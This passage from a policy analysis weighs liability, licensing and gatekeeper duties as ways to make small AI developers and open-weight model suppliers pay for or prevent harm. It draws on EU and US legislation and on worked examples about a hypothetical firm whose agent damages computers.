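A supplier that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the means by which liability could make developers careful.

| What the supplier can do | If it sells access | If it releases open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the risk | Yes, by customer or type of use | No, if downloads are free |
| Set conditions | Yes, and check some of them | Yes, in a licence, but it rarely learns of breaches |
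| See how developers use the model | Yes, in the traffic on its computers | No |
| Stop a dangerous developer | Yes, by closing the account | No |
| Correct a fault for everyone | Yes | No, because old copies remain in use |

Liability therefore mainly influences what the open-weight supplier does before release. The supplier might test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards, leave some dangerous material out of the training data, sell access for several months before publishing the weights, or decide not to publish them at all.

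The main objection to supplier liability is that it would suppress open release even when release does more good than harm. Open weights let researchers examine a model, let companies keep their data on their own machines, and give small developers an alternative to the largest laboratories. The supplier receives only part of these benefits but would pay for all the harm.

Suppose a supplier gains $50m a year from publishing a model, through publicity and sales of its own hosted version. Other people gain $300m a year, net of any damages developers pay. The harm that developers cannot pay for comes to $195m a year. Publishing the model leaves society $155m a year better off, but a supplier liable for all the unpaid harm would lose $145m a year by publishing, so it would keep the model private.

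Partial liability can correct the release decision. The supplier receives one-seventh of the total benefit, so the law could make it pay one-seventh of the unpaid harm. It would then owe about $28m and rightly release the model. If the unpaid harm were $500m, more than the total benefit of $350m, the supplier would owe about $71m and rightly keep the model private.

But a supplier that pays for one-seventh of the harm has too little reason to make the model safer. A $10m safety measure that prevented $30m of harm would save the supplier only $4.3m. A legislature could make suppliers pay for all the harm that a listed precaution would have prevented, but only a share of other harm. Suppliers would then take the precautions, and open release would remain affordable for models whose benefits justified it. This works only if someone can list the right precautions and tell afterwards what harm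 they would have prevented.

The case for supplier liability is weaker still because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American court may be unable to collect damages from them. If only American suppliers had to pay, small developers could build on Chinese models, and victims would be no better off. A government could make the companies that host those models liable instead. Few small developers own the computers needed to run the largest models, and a host such as Together AI can see traffic and close accounts. But host liability would not apply when developers rented computers and installed the model themselves.

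### The ruling on Google

American law on base-model suppliers is largely untested. The nearest thing to a precedent is a May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her son's death. Federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including several against Google. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it could support a legal claim.

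Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that Garcia's complaints concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a component's maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

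The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm. Garcia alleged that Google knew the product was dangerous and provided computing services the app needed. The companies later settled, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasoning may not apply to an ordinary supplier, because Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. A supplier that posts its weights online and never meets the developer takes no part in building the product, so victims would have to show that the base model was defective. That is difficult for a general-purpose model, because its dangerous abilities are often the ones that make it useful. For example, people can use a model's ability to find software faults either to repair software or to attack it.

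Basing liability on involvement also gives suppliers a reason to stay uninvolved. Lenders faced the same incentive after *Fleet Factors*. In 1996 Congress limited liability to lenders that actually take part in managing the borrower's operations, which protected lenders but still made close supervision risky. An AI supplier that reviews a developer's safety plan may learn enough to prevent an accident, but the review may also make the supplier easier to sue.

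Rules that base liability on what a supplier knew create a similar problem, because suppliers can reduce their liability by staying ignorant of risks. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their models. Strict liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, because the supplier would pay regardless of what it knew. A legislature that preferred a negligence rule could protect suppliers that investigate and act on what they find, and treat failure to investigate as negligence.

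### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. A victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume either in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

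The directive lets a victim sue both the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product unsafe. Each is liable for the full damage. If the invented firm built a defective base model into its agent and then ran out of money, a European consumer could claim the full damage from the model's supplier. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave the supplier.

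Fine-tuning may relieve the supplier of liability. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety rules. Where the rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. The supplier can then escape liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Courts will have to decide whether an open licence that permits modification keeps such changes within the supplier's control.

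The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company later builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software and the original authors are not. A hobbyist who publishes a model is therefore exempt. A company that releases a model free of charge to promote its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, and courts may disagree about where commercial activity begins.

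A manufacturer that has compensated a victim can normally recover money from the maker of the defective component. It can waive this right by contract if the component is software and its maker was a micro or small company when it put the software on the market. The waiver does not reduce victims' rights, and it costs the manufacturer little if the small company could never have paid. But it removes the small company's motive to prevent accidents whose damages it could have paid.

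None of this would help most victims of the invented firm's accident, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. Companies whose computers were damaged would have to rely on contracts or national law, which often requires proof of fault. The directive does cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it would matter much more for a chatbot like Character.AI's.

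The EU has a separate test for when someone who changes a model takes on the duties of its provider under the AI Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier does not know the original figure, it can use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one the Act classes as a systemic risk.

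Small developers will almost never reach that level. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 397 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes at most about 10²⁰ operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is nearly 300 times higher. The invented firm would not become the model's provider or be exposed to the fines of up to €15m that providers face. It might still become the manufacturer of a modified product under the liability directive, because a cheap change can remove a model's safeguards.

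### The dispute in Washington

Members of Congress disagree about whether AI developers or the companies that use their systems should pay for harm. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed treating AI systems as products in the AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025). Developers would pay for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product, and would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposed the bill, arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy.

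The bill has an unusual rule for cases where the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Victims can then recover whatever the developer would have owed from the deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system. The invented firm would probably count as a developer, because the definition includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. After its collapse, victims could therefore sue the businesses that used its agent. This would give those businesses a strong reason to ask about the firm's precautions and insurance before signing up.

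The rule works badly when the deployer is the insolvent company. If a Chinese supplier is beyond the court's reach and a small American company runs its model, the small company would be liable for the supplier's part in the harm as well as its own, with the same few assets. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would make them easier to sue but wouldn't ensure that they pay.

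A supplier could still be liable for its own part in the invented firm's accident. The bill excuses it from strict liability only if someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. When a developer and a deployer both contribute to harm, the bill makes each liable for the portion its conduct caused. If a court applied the same principle to the supplier and the firm, and found the supplier responsible for 30% of the $200m, the supplier would pay $60m and the firm $5m, leaving victims $135m short. Dividing liability this way is fair to the supplier but does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

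Other proposals, such as Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would protect developers. As VentureBeat describes it, the Act would shield them from lawsuits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would keep their usual duties to clients. A doctor can read a disclosure before relying on a model and usually carries malpractice insurance. If an agent damages a stranger's computer, the stranger has neither advantage, so this division of responsibility would not suit the invented firm's victims.

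A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, takes a similar approach to extreme harm. Leading developers would have to explain how they assess and reduce critical risks. Those that published the required reports would not be liable for disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1bn in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. This would remove the supplier's liability for the accidents that small developers are least able to pay for.

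Two recent proposals in Congress are stricter with developers. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would impose safety requirements on the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the act as a minimum that states could exceed.

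Civil penalties go to the government, so they would not by themselves compensate anyone. For victims of small developers, compensation would depend largely on whether the final text made suppliers liable to third parties and kept them liable after someone else had fine-tuned their models. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text when they published the outline.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a model bill for state legislatures that directly addresses fine-tuning. The bill would treat a frontier developer as its model's manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Suppliers of open weights can foresee that someone will remove their safeguards, so many of them would remain liable under this wording. The bill's statement of purpose mentions only substantial alteration, which would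 excuse more suppliers if courts relied on it. A developer, distributor or deployer could have to pay a victim in full, although the final shares would depend on how much each party had contributed.

A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury and would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so courts would not need to decide whether a base model is defective. But the bill would give suppliers of open weights the strongest reason to stop releasing them.

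### Contracts that move the cost

Companies in the supply chain can shift liability among themselves with an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. Since 2023, several large AI suppliers have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. A contract can also require the small developer to indemnify the supplier for claims about the developer's product. Common open-source licences disclaim the supplier's liability altogether.

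Licence terms bind only the people who accept them. If the law makes a supplier liable to strangers, a disclaimer in the developer's licence does not stop them from suing. The supplier can only try to recover any damages it pays from the developer afterwards.

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues for relying much more on contracts. In its proposal, AI agents would negotiate the terms for each use, so a supplier would accept more risk from a florist than from a hospital. The contracts could also provide compensation for third parties, and participating suppliers would receive protection from lawsuits. The newsletter does not expect this to handle catastrophes.

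A reader objected in a reply on the same page that the central dispute concerns people who have no contract with the developer. The terms a stranger would accept in such a contract depend on what he could win in court without one. Two companies that write a contract without him have an incentive to set his compensation too low, so lawmakers would have to decide the amount. Contracts are better for dividing the cost between a supplier and a developer after the law has given victims their rights.

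Some of the proposed laws would also limit that division. The U.S. Senate bill would prevent developers from using contracts with deployers to unreasonably limit their liability, and both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. These rules would protect a small company that cannot negotiate. Without them, if a fault in the base model caused $3m of damage, an indemnity could make the invented firm pay for a mistake it had no way to prevent.

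A complete ban on indemnities would go too far. If the firm's own carelessness caused the $3m of damage, an indemnity would rightly return the cost to the firm, which could pay it. Without one, the supplier might bear the cost of small accidents that the developer could prevent more cheaply. The law could void indemnities for faults in the base model and allow them for the developer's own changes and conduct. The supplier would still have reason to watch the firm, because an indemnity would be worth little after an accident that cost far more than the firm could pay.

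### If the supplier cannot pay either

The supplier may also run out of money. If one fault in its base model caused simultaneous accidents at 100 firms like the invented one, the supplier would owe $19.5bn. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the leading AI companies should together pay for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot cover. He bases this on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails.

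Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman expects companies to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits, because each would pay for the others' failures. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law. Companies might also form a mutual insurer that gave more cover to members with better precautions.

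Companies may take less care if their competitors pay for their accidents. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the liable company has spent everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as it does today. He also considers having competitors pay earlier, so that a liable company doing valuable safety work could survive and repay the money over time.

Friedman designed the scheme for a few frontier companies, and it would work poorly among small developers. Suppose 1,000 firms like the invented firm had to cover each other's unpaid harm. After a $200m accident, each of the other 999 would owe about $195,000. Getting one careless member to take care would save each of the others less than $1,000 a year, which would not pay for even a brief inspection. A firm would still save only $25,000 by taking care itself. If five large companies instead shared a possible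 $10bn shortfall, lowering one member's risk by half a percentage point would save each of the other four $12.5m a year.

The shared charge would at least make small developers pay for the average risk of their industry. With ten accidents a year, each developer would owe about $1.95m, enough to close many of the least valuable businesses. But careful firms would pay as much as careless ones unless the regulator could measure each firm's risk. Friedman's suggested measures would not help much, because a small fine-tuning job barely registers on them.

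A more promising extension would make the large suppliers cover the harm that small developers cannot pay for. The supplier of the base model would pay first, up to its legal limit, and the other large suppliers would contribute only if it became insolvent or a court could not reach it. This would protect victims when a small developer had built on a foreign model. It would also make companies that sell access to their models pay for accidents involving weights they did not release and cannot control. This would give them a reason to share safety tools with open-weight suppliers, but also to lobby for banning their competitors' releases. A regulator could reduce that conflict by charging each supplier according to the record of products built on its own models, and by using public money for harm from models whose suppliers it cannot charge.

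## Licensing and safety rules before release

A licensing scheme requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before it releases a product, so it does not depend on whether the developer can pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that whether such rules work better than lawsuits depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

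### The four tests applied to small developers

A firm usually understands its own business better than a regulator does, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. A small AI developer knows its customers and its agent's permissions, but it did not train the base model and may know little about how the model fails. A government laboratory that tests many models may know more. A regulator would also hear of more accidents. Among 1,000 firms like the invented one, it would learn of about ten accidents a year if all were careless and five if all were careful. A single firm might go a century before its first. The regulator can therefore judge basic precautions, such as limits on what an agent may change, while the developer can better decide how to test a particular feature.

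Small developers' limited ability to pay is the clearest argument for acting before harm occurs. Liability makes the hypothetical firm pay for only 2.5% of the harm it expects to cause.

Rules that apply before release are most useful against losses that are spread across many people or delayed, because the victims are less likely to sue. A company that loses $200m when an AI agent wrecks its computers will try hard to find someone to sue. People who lose $100 each probably will not, and victims of delayed harm may never learn who caused it.

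Liability costs less to run than licensing, because courts act only after an accident, while a licensing office must examine every applicant, including the harmless ones. Suppose a licence costs $100,000 a year per firm, counting both the firm's work and the regulator's. Getting a firm like the invented one to take care is worth $700,000 a year to society, so licensing pays only if at least one in seven licensed firms is that dangerous. If only ten of 1,000 developers are, licensing all 1,000 would cost $100m a year for a benefit of $7m.

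Shavell (1984) showed in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, why it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. A regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives a firm that knows it is unusually dangerous a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would if it relied on rules alone. But liability adds little for judgment-proof firms, so the regulator has less reason to relax its rules for them.

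### What should trigger the duty to apply

Because licensing is expensive when it covers harmless firms, much depends on what triggers the duty to apply.

| Trigger | Would it catch the invented firm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | No | It measures the training run, not what the product can do |
| Capability in tests | Yes, if the agent can also attack software | Someone must test a product to find out whether it needs a licence, and its developer would gain from a poor score |
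| Type of use | Yes, if the law lists agents that alter other people's software | A general-purpose tool escapes until a customer puts it to a listed use |
| Number of users | Perhaps not | A product with few customers can damage many strangers' machines |

The amount of computation used in training is the most common trigger for these rules because developers can calculate it before training begins. But a small fine-tuning job of about 10²⁰ operations is a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

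The base model may also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it was released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

A legislature could count the base model's training towards the fine-tuner's total. If the base model exceeded the threshold, every company that fine-tuned it would need a licence, including one that only summarises meeting notes.

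A better trigger would combine capability with use. A government laboratory could test each important base model once and list those that are good at dangerous tasks, such as attacking software. A developer would need a licence only if it built on a listed model and let its product act on other people's systems. If 40 of the 1,000 developers met both conditions, including all ten dangerous ones, licensing would cost $4m a year and gain $7m. Developers could check for themselves whether they needed to apply. The list would have to allow for fine-tuning that adds a dangerous ability the base model lacked.

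### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

The proposal closest to a full licensing scheme is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a company would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model, and that independent organisations would do the checking. They consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had called in September for the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

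The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would license the organisations that check developers rather than the developers themselves. The bill sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
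- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5bn and has spent at least $10bn. Licensed verifiers also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

The invented firm's revenue over three years is about $12m, so it would have none of these duties. It is less clear whether the firm could count as an ordinary frontier developer. That term covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer used to fine-tune an earlier model. A court would have to decide whether fine-tuning another company's frontier model amounts to training one. The answer could matter in an emergency because, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict frontier developers' models.

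The bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn in damage from a single incident, so the $200m accident would not qualify. Officials could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models within the law.

These limits are deliberate. A statement of support reproduced by Capitol Releases praises the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies". The bill could still help with small developers indirectly. It counts releasing a model's weights or enabling a new fine-tuning capability as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A large American supplier would then have to consider what others might do with its model before making such a change.

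LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July bill as still in House committees. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version has no binding federal safety standards but, like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. A Senate draft that Stan described in September also included a power to block unsafe models.

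The White House has relied on agreements with AI companies. In July, it was preparing a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse to take part. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

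In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary, so it does not legally bind them, and it places no duties on small developers that build on their models.

The EU AI Act requires checks before a high-risk system goes on the market, but most providers may carry out the checks themselves. Small companies can use a simplified form for their technical documents and pay lower fees when an outside body must assess them. They also get priority and usually free access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops a product under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act, though it must still pay for any harm to third parties. For a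 judgment-proof firm, a fine is the more effective of these two threats, so the authority's supervision has to make up for its removal.

### What an applicant would have to show

The invented firm could not realistically run enough tests to prove that its agent is safe enough. The agent does 20,000 jobs a year with a 1% yearly risk of disaster, which is one chance in two million per job. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher, the firm would need about six million test jobs without a disaster, and the tests would have to closely resemble its customers' systems.

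Testing can establish more modest claims. If the firm says that its agent strays outside its permitted systems in fewer than one job in 10,000, about 30,000 test jobs without a violation would support this, and would cost $30,000 at $1 a job. The regulator should therefore ask mainly for precautions that an examiner can inspect. The firm could show that software outside the model enforces the limits on the agent's permissions, that a named person receives alerts and can halt every copy of the agent within minutes, and that the logs record each change the agent makes.

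The government could do the testing itself or license private examiners. Private examiners can expand faster, but a developer that chooses and pays its own examiner will prefer a lenient one. To counter this, the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to revoke an examiner's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the examiner had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Examiners must also be independent of the AI industry. The revocation rule is promising for small developers, since an established examiner with many clients has much more at stake than any one of them.

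Licensing also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has the capacity to evaluate models on time. If each application took one engineer two weeks, 1,000 small developers would need about 45 engineers, not counting renewals. The narrower trigger, which covers 40 firms, would need two.

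### Conditions and changes

A licence would normally require the developer, for as long as the product is in use, to keep to the approved permissions, report serious incidents and remain able to stop the product. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). A small developer can stop the product if it runs it on its own or rented computers, but not after it has published the weights.

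Developers also change their products often. Requiring a new application for every change would delay security fixes, but never requiring one might allow an approved product to become much less safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices include a plan for future changes in their original application. Once the plan is approved, they can make those changes without applying again. A licence for the invented firm might similarly allow new training data and minor updates if the agent passes the same tests, but require approval before the agent gains access to a new kind of system.

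### How losing a licence deters

The threat of losing a licence deters firms with few assets because it puts their future earnings at risk. After paying for care and allowing for expected damages, the invented firm makes $1.675m a year. Suppose losing its licence would cost the owners about three years of that profit, or $5m. Skipping care saves them $275,000 a year, so they will comply if inspectors have more than a 5.5% chance of catching them. If the regulator could also impose a $1m fine, a chance above 4.6% would be enough.

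A fine that took all the firm's assets would deter as well as the loss of its licence, but owners can withdraw assets, unlike the right to operate, before a fine is imposed. No fine could deter a subsidiary with only $100,000, but it would take the precaution to keep a licence worth $5m if the chance of detection were above 6%.

Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) offers evidence from banking, where owners also had a valuable licence and could leave others with their losses. American banks with more valuable charters held more capital and appeared less risky to large depositors. Keeley argued that growing competition had made charters less valuable and so encouraged banks to take more risk. The study compared banks and did not measure the effect of regulators threatening to revoke charters, so it supports the general idea that a valuable licence discourages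 risk-taking more than it supports any particular penalty.

The threat of losing a licence does little to deter an owner who plans to leave the business soon or reopen under another name. The regulator should therefore license named managers as well as the company, and refuse new applications from people whose previous firm lost its licence. The threat also does little to make a firm with low profits careful. A business that gains only $400,000 a year would make $75,000 if it took care, so its owners might prefer to save $275,000 this year by not taking care and risk closure. Closing that firm would be right, because its business does more harm than good.

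Procedural rules can further weaken the threat of losing a licence. American agencies must generally warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before they revoke or suspend its licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. If every firm could count on a warning, the invented firm would skip the precaution until inspectors arrived and then take it. To prevent this, the agency could make the precaution a licence condition and require a manager to certify each year that it is in place. A false certificate would be strong evidence of a wilful breach.

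Regulators may also hesitate to close a firm whose customers depend on it, so the threat of a shorter suspension is more believable. One month without the agent would cost the owners about $167,000 in earnings, so a regulator could suspend the firm for a month over poor records and for a year or more over a missing safeguard.

### What licensing costs makers of medical devices

Medical device regulation is an example of how requiring approval before sale affects small companies. In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device usually needs 510(k) clearance, which requires showing the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

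The FDA charges small companies less. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for a 510(k) application was $24,335, or $6,084 for a company with sales of up to $100m. The fee for premarket approval was $540,783, or $135,196 for a small company. Companies with sales of up to $30m could have this fee waived on their first application.

Fees are a small part of the cost, however. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed more than 200 companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010) and found that bringing a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost an average of $31m, of which $24m went on activities linked to the FDA. These figures probably overstate the cost of regulation itself. Industry groups supported the survey, companies with complaints had more reason to answer it, and a responsible company would have done some of the testing anyway. But even if the true figure were a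 tenth as large, a discount of $18,000 on the fee would make little difference. The same is probably true of the EU's lower assessment fees for AI companies.

Delay matters more. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first companies to bring a new type of high-risk device to market waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than those that followed. Stern estimated that this could add at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first. The same delay would cost the invented firm's owners about $1m in profit and society about $0.4m, and a start-up with no other income might run out of money.

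Stern also found that the extra waiting time had little to do with how technically novel a device was. The extra wait fell considerably once the FDA published clear guidelines for that type of product. An AI regulator could therefore help small applicants more by publishing a test procedure for each class of product than by cutting its fees.

A licensing regime could also let developers rely on earlier approvals, as the 510(k) process does for medical devices. A firm that used an approved base model with an approved set of restrictions would have to prove only that its own additions were safe. But small differences could accumulate over successive approvals. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the American market through 510(k) clearance, and the company recalled it in 2010 after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

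Stricter approval does not always make products safer. Rogers (2022), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less demanding category. After the change, more firms entered the market, and small and inexperienced firms in particular produced more inventions. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase, and in some categories they fell. Rogers attributes the fall to litigation, because premarket approval protects manufacturers from many lawsuits and deregulation removes that protection.

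This is a serious challenge to licensing in general, but less of a challenge to licensing judgment-proof developers, who have little to fear from the lawsuits that would replace it. It still suggests that an AI licence should not protect its holder from liability. With that protection, a firm that could pay damages would lose its reason to do more than the licence required.

### Duties for clouds, app stores and hosting sites

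Some developers will never apply for a licence. The law can try to reach them by requiring the companies they rely on for services to refuse them. Kraakman called such companies gatekeepers in *Gatekeepers: The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy* (1986), and set out four conditions under which it makes sense to give them duties. Ordinary penalties must have failed to deter the wrongdoers, and the gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. The gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and to detect it at a reasonable cost.

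Penalties do little to deter judgment-proof developers, who cannot pay them in full. A cloud provider also has little reason of its own to refuse careless customers, because it earns money from them and usually owes their victims nothing. But a developer refused by one cloud provider can try a smaller one or one abroad, and small models run on a desktop computer. Apple and Google control the distribution of most phone apps, but a company can sell a software-repair agent from its own website.

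Gatekeepers such as payment companies and hosting sites can restrict the sharing of AI models, but their power is limited. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, another hosting site, where users had uploaded copies.

The cost of detection depends on what the law requires gatekeepers to look for. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses but often not what the customer's software does. Judging whether an agent is safe would therefore be much more expensive for the provider than looking up a licence number in a public register. Kraakman compared gatekeepers that exclude people to bouncers and those that supervise them over time to chaperones. Cloud providers, app stores and payment companies are better suited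 to the bouncer role. A company that runs the model for the developer sees the model's requests and answers, so it could also act as a chaperone.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Because the reporting requirement covered only large training runs, it would again have missed developers who fine-tune existing models. The identity checks would still have been useful, because a regulator needs to know who is behind an unlicensed product.

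Heavy penalties could lead gatekeepers to refuse small customers. Suppose a provider makes $400 on a $2,000 fine-tuning job and would owe $100,000 for serving a firm that should have had a licence. If it saw a 1% chance of making that mistake, the expected penalty would be $1,000, more than its profit, and it would turn the customer away. The law can prevent this by protecting providers from the penalty if they check the register and keep a record of the customer's answers.

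### Objections to licensing

A regulator that knows little about AI may require the wrong things, which is a strong argument against detailed rules. But a simple precaution can be worth requiring even if it costs more than it saves at many firms. Some licensed firms might have an accident risk of only 0.2% a year, instead of the invented firm's 1%. If the $300,000 precaution halves that risk, it prevents $200,000 of expected harm at each of these safer firms, a net loss of $100,000. At a firm with the 1% risk, it produces a net gain of $700,000. The rule therefore does more good than harm if more than one firm in eight has the higher risk. It won't help if the precaution doesn't work, so the regulator should compare accident reports from firms using different safeguards and drop requirements that make no difference.

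Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent evaluations.

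Companies keep some influence even when the task is taken away from them, because they can lobby the regulator. With small developers, the more likely danger is that established companies will support rules too demanding for new competitors to meet. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than comparable workers who did not. This is consistent with licences keeping competitors out, though the gap may partly reflect skill differences that the study could not measure.

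Scarce licences are worth more, so the threat of losing one deters better, but customers pay higher prices as a result. Limiting the number of licences would be a poor way to strengthen deterrence of small AI developers. Deterring the invented firm takes only a 5.5% chance of detection, which a regulator could achieve by inspecting fewer than six firms in 100 each year if inspections were reliable. The regulator should license every applicant that passes the published tests.

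A provisional licence could reduce the harm from delay. The regulator might let the invented firm start immediately but restrict its agent to 5% of the systems it hopes to serve. If damage rises in proportion to the number of systems, the largest accident would cause $10m of damage instead of $200m. Even if the firm took no care, the expected harm during a six-month review would be only $50,000. The firm would earn some revenue in the meantime, and its records would help the regulator decide whether to grant a full licence.

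Licensing is harder to enforce against operators abroad. It is aimed mainly at careless businesses rather than criminals, who will not apply for a licence anywhere. Most careless businesses want paying customers, a bank account and a company name they can advertise. As with compulsory insurance, a country with a large market can require its businesses and payment companies to refuse developers that do not comply. That would affect the invented firm if it moved overseas but kept selling to American companies, but not someone who gives an agent away or uses it only to attack others.

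## Choosing and combining the remedies

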